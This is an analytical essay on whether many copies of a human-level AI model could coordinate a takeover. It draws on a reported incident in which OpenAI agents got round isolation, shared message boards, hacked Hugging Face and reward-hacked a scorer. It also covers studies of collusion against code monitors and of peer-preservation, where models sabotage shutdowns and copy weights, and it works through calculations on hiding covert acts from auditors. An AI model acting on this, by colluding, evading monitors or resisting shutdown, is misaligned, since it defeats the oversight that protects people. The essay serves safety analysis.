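OpenAI's agents shared a test, a developer and a computer network. Instances working for unrelated organisations would usually share only the developer.

| Requirement | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Instances at the bank, the ministry and the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | They all wanted to pass the same test | Their tasks differ, so a shared goal would have to come from training |
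| Recognition | They could see traces of one another's work | They may know that the model is popular but not who uses it |
| Channel | They found one inside OpenAI's systems | They have none unless someone connects them or they find one on the internet |
| Timing | They set deadlines by message, often badly | They would need messages or a date that every copy could guess |

The agents' goal came from the task OpenAI had given them, and nothing in the investigation shows that training had given them a hidden one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as a common problem in training and evaluation. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases. An agent that found the board may therefore have treated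 the requests there much like instructions from a colleague. The incident shows that copies can work together when they have similar goals, but it is much weaker evidence that copies in a bank and a ministry would have similar goals.

The way the agents found a channel is more worrying for defenders. Earlier agents had left messages in the same software store in late June. After an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages. Agents launched from the next day onwards set up two new message boards within about five hours of each other, and the agent that started the more popular one didn't know about the other. The new agents were in a similar position to their predecessors and had the same idea, without needing to remember what their predecessors had done.

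On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent also invented mailboxes, apparently without having seen the first one, and this time others copied the practice and it spread. The agents seem to have had the same idea because they were similar, but to have needed communication to turn it into a shared practice.

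Their coordination was also full of mistakes. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Agents ignored holds and overwrote one another's work. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unintended action. At least 19 agents responded that day by adding cryptographic signatures to their messages so that others could check who had sent them, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was collusion with a lot of miscoordination. The agents had days to recover from their errors, but a plan that depended on everyone acting within the same minute would have gone badly.

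Even so, Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even in a very long run. This supports the middle version of the footprint claim, because numbers and communication made up for some missing ability. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* likewise observes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence but were well coordinated. Working as a group improved their judgement much less. The board based several days of work on one mistaken belief about the scorer, and copies that think alike have difficulty correcting one another.

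Hubinger's prediction that similar AIs would defect together or not at all was roughly right about the agents on the board. More than 90% of the 533 that were active at the height of the attack joined it. But those agents were only a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and many of them had been looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. Whether a copy joined depended on its situation as well as its weights. His critic was arguably right about warnings, since the group did something dramatic long before it could hide it. This doesn't refute the mutiny argument, though, because these agents weren't planning a takeover and so had no reason to keep quiet until they could win one.

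### Coordination between unconnected instances

The bank's instance and the ministry's can exchange messages without reaching OpenAI's internal systems if both can use the internet. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also passed files to one another through outside services. Any two instances that can edit public websites could communicate this way, but they would first have to choose the same website. The agents on the wiki all belonged to one company, so the case doesn't show that copies working for different organisations would look for each other.

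Olli Järviniemi (2025) tested a version of this problem in *Subversion via Focal Points*. He asked two copies of a model to write instructions for two AIs, one that writes programs and one that checks programs for hidden flaws. The copies succeeded if the checker caught every flawed program in a test set but passed a flawed program from the writer. This required them to choose the same secret sign without communicating, such as an odd name in the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom succeeded, mostly because its copies chose different signs, though they sometimes agreed on one that wasn't obvious. Järviniemi told the copies to collude, so the experiment tested whether they could, not whether they would try to unprompted. The model dates from early 2025, and later models may well do better.

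Instances may not need a shared meeting place to act together. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 AI agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list, and both earned a reward if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and never saw the whole group. After enough rounds, most of the group was using the same name. So if a bank's instance deals with a supplier's, and the supplier's deals with a ministry's, a common practice could in principle spread between the bank and the ministry without direct contact. A hidden plot would be harder to spread this way, because the agents in the game were openly rewarded for matching and could fail many times without harm.

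Copies may also be able to pass on traits that other models can't pick up. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The lists didn't mention owls, but after training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect didn't appear when the two models had different origins. This is a poor way to send an urgent message, because someone has to train the receiving copy on the sender's output. The effect matters more for whether a goal could pass from one generation of a model to the next, because developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote.

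*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect one another without being told to. Seven leading models received ordinary tasks in which following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. The models sometimes made deliberate errors to prevent this, interfered with the shutdown process or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. They did so more often for cooperative models, but also for uncooperative ones. The situations were invented, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. If it also occurs in real use, this behaviour would weaken one obstacle to collusion, which is that instances outside a plot might report it.

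Each of these experiments tests one requirement, and the experimenter usually supplies the rest. Järviniemi gave his copies their goal, and the agents in the naming game received both a goal and partners. A group of instances at unrelated firms would have to meet all four requirements on their own while doing their ordinary work.

### How near this came to a takeover

Cotra, one of the three investigators, who also wrote the story about Alex, gives her own view of the incident in a blog post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately and gone looking for answers to their tasks. She was surprised by how many agents there were and how much they did for one another. She thinks that, compared with the cheating developers had reported six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

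Cotra is comparing how ambitious and cooperative the agents were with what people had seen before. She doesn't mean that a takeover was 50% likely or that the agents had done half the work of one. In the typical case from early 2026, a single agent changed a test so that it would pass, or looked at an answer it wasn't supposed to see. By July, over a thousand agents were sharing projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra thinks another change of this size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a secret group of copies running inside an AI company.

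She expects the most advanced agents to be able to do this within about six months. Later in her scenario, the group would bring in newer and more capable models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gain control of the company as people handed over more of its work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's AI, which could let the group seize power by force.

Cotra's route needs far less coordination between unrelated organisations than the case of the bank and the ministry. The copies would start in the same company, where they could find one another as the agents did in July, and they would gain reach through the company's later deployments. The route also relies on newer models being more capable. It therefore supports the weak version of the footprint claim more than the middle one, and it depends more on one critical position than on how many places use the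 model.

In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, the commentator Richard Hanania (2026) agrees that there are reasons for concern but thinks some coverage of such incidents has been too alarmist. He compares the incidents to crash tests in which engineers have removed the seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes. Many of these crashes would kill real passengers, but it would be wrong to conclude that people can't make cars safe.

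His comparison is fair in some respects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had also asked them to break into software and then given many of them tasks they couldn't complete honestly, neither of which applies to a model that answers a ministry's letters.

The comparison with a crash test works less well for isolation, the safeguard that matters most to coordination. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they got round this. The safeguards it deliberately switched off for GPT-5.6 Sol were filters against dangerous cyber activity. Those filters might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but it isn't clear that they would have stopped agents from asking one another for help. The comparison is also weaker because the damage reached a company that had no part in the test.

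Cotra's forecast depends on agents becoming much better at hiding from people. The investigators found that in July the agents very rarely reasoned about how to do this. The agents worked hard to fool the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained disguised commands, but all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Nobody has tested that with the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI shut it down after the incident and restricted access to it.

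## How much planning a takeover would need

Copies of a misaligned model would need a workable plan to take over, even if they shared a goal, could exchange messages, had learned to hide from people, and had all the access they wanted. They would have to choose steps that lead to control over humanity's future, take them in an order that works, and keep people from reacting until it was too late. Whether human-level ability is enough depends on how many steps the plan has, how often each one fails, and what happens after a failure.

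### When an attempt is worth making

In an essay from February 2025, Carlsmith separates *easy* power-seeking, which would very probably succeed if an AI tried it, from *non-easy* power-seeking, which has a real chance of success but could well fail. He compares the non-easy kind to robbing a local drug store, which you might get away with, but the difficulty affects whether you try.

Arguments that AIs would try to take over often rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all want it. Carlsmith thinks he left this idea too vague in some of his earlier work, because an AI can have a reason to seek power and better reasons not to. He therefore compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. He asks how content the AI would be to carry on as normal, how much it wants the power, how much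 it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failing.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and will have to live abroad under another name. If she fails, the police may catch her. Her decision also depends on how much she likes her job.

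Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI would do exact sums, but the rough one for coup plotters, with a term added for carrying on as normal, shows why the difference between easy and non-easy matters. Let *p* be the chance of success, *x* the value of success after subtracting the unpleasantness of getting there, *F* the cost of failure, and *S* the value of carrying on as normal. The attempt is worth making when

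*p* × *x* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*.

Suppose an AI values continuing to do its job at 10 and a failed takeover at −60. If a takeover has a 99% chance of success, the AI has reason to try as long as it values success at more than about 11. That threshold rises to 80 if the chance is 50%, and to 640 if it is 10%. So a slight preference for ruling the world over doing its job is enough reason to try when taking power is easy, but the AI has to want power very badly when it is hard.

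An AI with a decisive strategic advantage can win easily, and probably in many different ways, so if it dislikes killing people, for example, it can look for a way that avoids this. A human-level model with a large footprint also has many places to start from, but most of its plans could easily fail, so its dislikes and its fear of failure still affect whether it tries. A defender of the middle version of the footprint claim therefore has to say more about the model's motives than someone who expects superintelligence does.

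Each AI also gains less from a takeover if it has to share the gains with AIs that have different goals. Suppose success is worth 640 to a single AI, which makes an attempt just worthwhile at a 10% chance of success. If ten AIs split that equally, each gets 64, and the attempt needs a 56% chance. Copies that all want the same state of the world avoid this problem. Even then, Carlsmith says, someone who predicts a joint takeover has to explain why the AIs would work together rather than strike a bargain that leaves people with a real share of power.

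When power-seeking is hard, moderate precautions can add up. Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation control*, which shapes what it wants. A software-enforced payment limit makes theft harder, and training the model to be reluctant to lie makes theft less attractive. Neither has to be perfect. He points out that societies discourage crime in both ways, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

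He still thinks people could be in danger before any one AI can win by itself. He describes *global vulnerability conditions*, in which humanity keeps its power only because AIs choose not to take it or people succeed in restricting what AIs can do. He expects society to enter such a condition by default, partly because people would probably have to rely on some powerful AIs to restrain others. He also says it isn't clear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AI copies that were only somewhat better than people. That supports Karnofsky's case, although "somewhat better" is a little more than the middle version allows.

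### How long a secret lasts

If discovery would ruin a plan, every secret step makes it riskier. To use invented figures, suppose each covert act, such as hiding a flaw in a bank's software, independently has a 0.1% chance of being discovered. The chance that every act stays hidden is then 37% for 1,000 acts and 0.7% for 5,000. The same calculation applies to a thousand AI instances that might each report a plot.

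What people do after a discovery matters as much as how often they make one. If they removed only the instance they had caught, the model would still complete all but about five acts of a 5,000-act plan. If the vendor instead withdrew every instance after the first discovery, the model would complete an average of 992 acts before then. Extending the plan to a million acts would raise that average to no more than 999.

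Under these assumptions, adding 1,000 more acts cuts the chance of staying hidden to 37% of what it was. The extra acts are worthwhile only if they make the plan at least 2.7 times as likely to work if it stays hidden, which is impossible for a plan that already has a good chance of working.

Discoveries probably wouldn't be independent, though. Copies of one model would tend to use the same tricks, and auditors tend to look for the same things. Suppose there is a 90% chance that auditors can't recognise the model's trick at all, and a 10% chance that they can recognise it and have a 1% chance of catching each act. The average chance of discovery is still 0.1% per act. But the chance that all 5,000 acts stay hidden is now about 90%, because auditors who can't recognise the trick would miss it however often the model used it.

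The next table adds one more invented number, the chance that a plan of each size would work if nobody discovered it.

| Covert acts | Plan works if it stays hidden | Overall chance if discoveries are independent | Overall chance if discoveries are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 29% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.7% | 90% |

If each act carries a separate risk of detection, the model does best with a plan of moderate size, because using more of its footprint exposes it. If the copies share a method that nobody knows how to detect, it does best by acting everywhere. The model may be unable to tell which case applies, and a wrong guess would greatly reduce its chance of success. For example, a plan of 5,000 acts that assumed auditors couldn't detect the method would almost certainly fail if each act in fact carried a separate risk.

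A model deployed in 10,000 places could misbehave in only the 20 best-placed instances, which would have a 98% chance of all staying hidden. Wide deployment helps here because it gives the model more positions to choose from. But each instance has to determine whether it is one of the 20. If 100 others act by mistake, the chance falls to 89%, and if the instances message each other to check, people could discover the messages.

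A model also has less to hide if people have already given it access. Breaking into a payment system may leave traces for months, but a model that a firm has already connected to the system can do honest work until the chosen day. If all the instances then act within a few minutes, people will discover the first act too late to prevent the others. This may be the best plan for a widely deployed model because it needs hardly any secret preparation. However, the instances could not rehearse together, so they would have to succeed on the first attempt and then hold on to what they had gained while people who now knew about them tried to take it back.

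Timing is a worse problem for instances that don't coordinate. Carlsmith observes that if AIs go rogue independently, enough of them have to do so close together, or people will have time to deal with one before the next begins. Suppose 50 instances in critical positions each rebel on a random day of the year. That averages about one rebellion a week, and the vendor can prevent most of them if it understands the first few quickly enough. The strong version of the footprint claim therefore requires something that makes the instances rebel at about the same time, such as the social breakdown in Christiano's story of sudden collapse.

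### Careless institutions

Defenders would have to react unusually quickly to withdraw every instance after one discovery. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an April 2026 essay, argues that most takeover stories assume fairly competent defenders, so the AI in them has to be brilliant. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It proposes asking what a moderately intelligent AI could do to a civilisation that responds badly to new technology.

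The essay gives many examples of people responding badly. In one, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the reward in a training run. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the reversed reward pushed the model to write the most explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. In another, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent to her own email. It began deleting her messages and ignored her attempts to stop it until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand.

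The essay then imagines larger failures of the same kind. A minister orders a developer to switch off its safety filters because they hurt the country's industry. A company leaves out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%. In the most extreme case, AIs slowly develop a dangerous virus with the help of human sympathisers, who describe some of the work on public blogs. Some people object but can't stop it, and those who could are busy or think the worry is exaggerated.

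Suppose people in the illustration above treat nine out of ten discoveries as ordinary bugs, fix them and keep using the model. The chance that an act leads to withdrawal is then 0.01%, and the chance that a plan of 5,000 acts avoids withdrawal rises from 0.7% to 61%. This carelessness helps the model as much as becoming ten times better at hiding would, so the ability that a takeover requires depends partly on how people respond when they find something odd.

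These two accidents are less worrying than the essay's imagined failures, because people did notice the problem. Another of its real examples is closer to those failures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has said that he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against theft of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". By his account, the HR department told him that his concerns were racist and unconstructive, and OpenAI later fired him. The examples show that clever organisations make silly mistakes, and perhaps that they don't always welcome warnings, but not that people would keep treating an AI's attempts to gain power as bugs after those attempts began to do serious harm. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI shut down the model that had carried out most of it.

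Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the essay, is that AI development itself depends on many things working. This reader imagines AIs that are good at hacking and fraud but not at writing secure code. They fill machine-learning software with hidden weaknesses and scientific archives with plausible nonsense, and are rumoured to have spoiled the latest chip designs. The internet becomes nearly useless, people go back to paper, and chip factories mostly stop production. This would be a terrible outcome, but it would stop the AIs too. Careless institutions make it easier for AIs to do damage, but an AI trying to take over would need much of what it might destroy.

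The essay also assumes AIs that are slightly above human level in the fields that matter and can do new scientific work. It supports the weak version of the footprint claim, because such AIs would fail against competent defenders but might succeed against careless ones.

### Planning over weeks and months

The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks is the *time horizon* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The tasks are mostly software work with clear goals.

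Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. A plan that would take the person 160 hours is ten times longer. If the model is equally likely to go wrong at any point and can't recover from mistakes, it has a 50% chance of getting through each 16-hour stretch. Its chance of finishing the plan is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about one in a thousand.

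Running many copies can make up for much of this. An AI could divide the plan into ten 16-hour parts, give each part to five copies, and keep whichever attempt works. The chance that at least one copy succeeds at a given part would then be 97%, and the chance that all ten parts succeed would be 73%. This is the best argument that many human-level copies could carry out a plan that none of them could complete alone.

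Making 50 attempts works only if the copies can tell which ones succeeded, the attempts don't all fail for the same reason, and the 25 or so that fail don't spoil the plan. Ordinary software work often meets these conditions, because a programmer can run the tests, throw away the bad attempts and try again. A plot usually doesn't meet them. For example, the copies can't find out whether a general will change sides without asking him, and if he refuses, he may tell someone.

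A long time horizon is also weak evidence of how a model would do against opponents, because nobody in such tests is trying to catch it or undo its work. But the measure may underrate groups, since in July OpenAI's agents kept shared projects going for longer than any one agent lasted. They were worse at judging whether a project was worth doing. For example, they spent a long time trying to fool a scorer that apparently didn't exist.

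Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, takes a darker view of the same incident. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were any tendency to see people as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. Both are about what the agents wanted. Their mistake about the scorer suggests that they also needed better judgement, because a group that misunderstands its situation for days could easily ruin a plan that depends on what governments and armies will do. (Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself.)

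A long plot is only worthwhile for a model whose goals extend far enough into the future. In Carlsmith's example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power but may not have time to steal any. Many jobs that people give AI are similarly short. Others, such as helping a company grow over five years, give a model a reason to plan much further ahead. Training could also produce long-term goals by accident. Carlsmith mentions a model whose idea of harmlessness includes preventing harm in the distant future. Wide deployment of a model doesn't show how many of its instances have long-term goals.

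### Dangerous steps in hopeless plans

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI judges its own chances of success fairly well. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) makes this assumption explicit. In that framework, the AI must see some realistic chance that a takeover attempt would succeed, and its estimate must be at least decently accurate. Carlsmith allows that one could drop the assumption of accuracy.

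*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that training can make a model seek power even when power wouldn't help it achieve anything. Rewards during training might reinforce the habit, or the model might take on a character that behaves this way. Today's AI abilities are also uneven. A model can be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, and poor at judging whether a particular hack would help a larger plan. Such a model could successfully carry out dangerous actions as part of a plan that had no plausible chance of working.

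If the instance at the bank wanted to make itself indispensable, it might delete the backup copies of the payment records so that only it could restore them. The deletion would work, but the rest of the plan is absurd, because the bank would switch the instance off and hire engineers to rebuild the records from other banks' data. The instance would gain nothing, but thousands of people would not receive their wages for a week.

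Taylor illustrates his argument with scenarios, which can show only that something could happen. The Hugging Face attack is a real case that partly fits the pattern he describes, because the agents hacked skilfully but judged poorly what the hacking would achieve. They were trying to pass a test, not gain power, so the case supports his point about uneven ability better than his point about motives.

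A commenter in a discussion of *can the ai afford to wait* thinks premature attacks are extremely likely if AIs are as dangerous as the most pessimistic people believe. An AI might attack too early because it is overconfident, or because it is desperate when its training is about to change it.

If Taylor is right, the risk of failure is a weak deterrent. A sensible model holds back when its chance of success is 10%, but a model that misjudges its chances, or doesn't consider them, goes ahead anyway. People then have to rely more on option control, which means limiting what the model can do, and Taylor recommends more of it. He also expects these ill-judged takeover attempts to come earlier than rational ones, since they require only the skill to carry out the individual steps.

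Wide deployment makes misguided takeover attempts more harmful, because more instances are in a position to do damage. These attempts need no coordination, and each could do serious harm. But they can't support the claim that a widely deployed AI could take over, since by definition they would fail. They would also give people plenty of warning, unless people dismissed most of them as bugs.

### How much time a plot would have

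If a plot took many months, the copies would have to remain among the most capable AIs for that long. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

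rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes Amodei's essay and recommends ignoring whatever AI companies say about risk. Their leaders signed a public warning in 2023 and then, in this writer's view, sped up. They released several more models after agreeing that they should pace the frontier. The complaint is fair, but a warning can be true even if the person who gave it doesn't act on it. The companies' conduct does give outsiders a reason to want independent evidence.

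If Amodei is right about the speed, copies of a human-level model may have little time before a better model replaces them. They could rush and accept a lower chance of success, or they could try to give the next model their goals and leave the takeover to it. The second plan might require much less of them, because they would need to control one company's training process rather than the world. But a more capable model would then be the one that took over.

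Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and says the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He acknowledges that nobody has a quantitative model or similar past events from which to calculate such a number. By a takeover he means that AIs decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military.

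Christiano's forecast offers little support for the middle version, however. He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents, but he also expects them to be better than the best people at almost everything. His warning about the next year concerns systems that people "would have very little chance of competing with" (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). These AIs would have both numbers and superior ability, so we can't tell from his forecast how far numbers alone would get them.

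### What the AIs would have to win

How good a plan has to be also depends on its goal. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI.

- *Domination* means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. Bales concentrates on cases where the AIs actually use this power.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
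- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

A misaligned instance in one ministry could dominate and partly incapacitate people on a small scale. It could hold back a pensioner's money until she signed over her house, which would be domination. If she then couldn't afford to heat her flat or visit her family, it would have partly incapacitated her. This takes little planning and no help from other instances. But an AI takeover, as defined at the start, means disenfranchisement, and cruelty to thousands of pensioners wouldn't bring that about.

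Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AIs gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* people. Power to do things can grow without reducing anyone else's power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more as well. Illegitimate power over people, however, always reduces someone else's power. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect AIs to want power to do things, so a further argument is needed to show that they would take power away from people.

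Part of that argument concerns how ambitious the AIs' goals are. Bales contrasts a trading system that aims to give sound advice on one trade within the next minute with one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. The first has no reason to take over the world, but the second might try to seize all the resources it could and treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales regards it as an open question whether AIs will develop goals of the second kind.

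He also thinks AIs would have a reason to control people only if their abilities fell within what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where they could overpower people but still needed their labour or feared their resistance. Weaker AIs couldn't take control, and much stronger ones wouldn't need to, because they could do all the work themselves and would have nothing to fear from people. The stronger AIs might still harm people by taking the resources people live on.

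If human-level AIs could overpower people at all, they would probably still depend on human labor afterwards. People would still mine copper, repair power lines and run most of the factories that make chips. The AIs would therefore need a plan for getting millions of people who hated them to keep working, month after month, and for preventing any of them from cutting the power. A superintelligence with its own robots to do this work would have a much simpler problem.

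Force might not be the best way to obtain that labour. Bales compares AIs to countries, which can go to war for what other countries produce but often do better by trading for it. Even the winner of a war suffers losses. People under attack would fight back, using whatever AIs they still controlled, and might side with some AIs against others. An AI of modest ability could decide that paying people was safer than ruling them. Bales grants that it might still use money and manipulation to gain power over them, but anyone who argues this has to explain how ordinary business would lead to domination.

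In his most ambitious example, humanity keeps the Earth and a flourishing society on it, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AIs wouldn't need to rule people, who would live well but have no say in almost everything that happened. However widely a model was deployed in today's banks and ministries, that alone wouldn't get it to other stars. Its copies would first have to become far better at science and engineering than people are now, or build something that was.

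Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to gain an extremely large amount of power, and that the arguments for expecting this are speculative. He guesses that AIs won't seek power insatiably. But he gives three reasons why they might be good at acquiring it: some AIs could be substantially more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks, AIs could outnumber people, and people could willingly hand them a great deal of power. The last two depend on how AIs are deployed, and he doesn't say how far they could make up for a lack of superior capability.

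To take over by force, AIs would have to win what *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) calls hard power. Steckler takes the recent incidents of agents hacking companies seriously but doubts that they are early signs of AIs overthrowing governments by military force, which he thinks is much harder than many people suggest. He would rather focus on poorly controlled AI in armed forces, which is already a large danger. Many of the remedies would also reduce the risk of takeover, and he expects security officials to accept them more readily than dramatic stories.

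One of the views he criticises is Cotra's account of a rogue group of agents that starts inside an AI company. The account depends on governments and armies relying fully on the company's systems, which they don't yet do. Until then, even if copies of a model controlled every computer in a defence ministry, they would still need people to fly and repair the aircraft and deliver the fuel.
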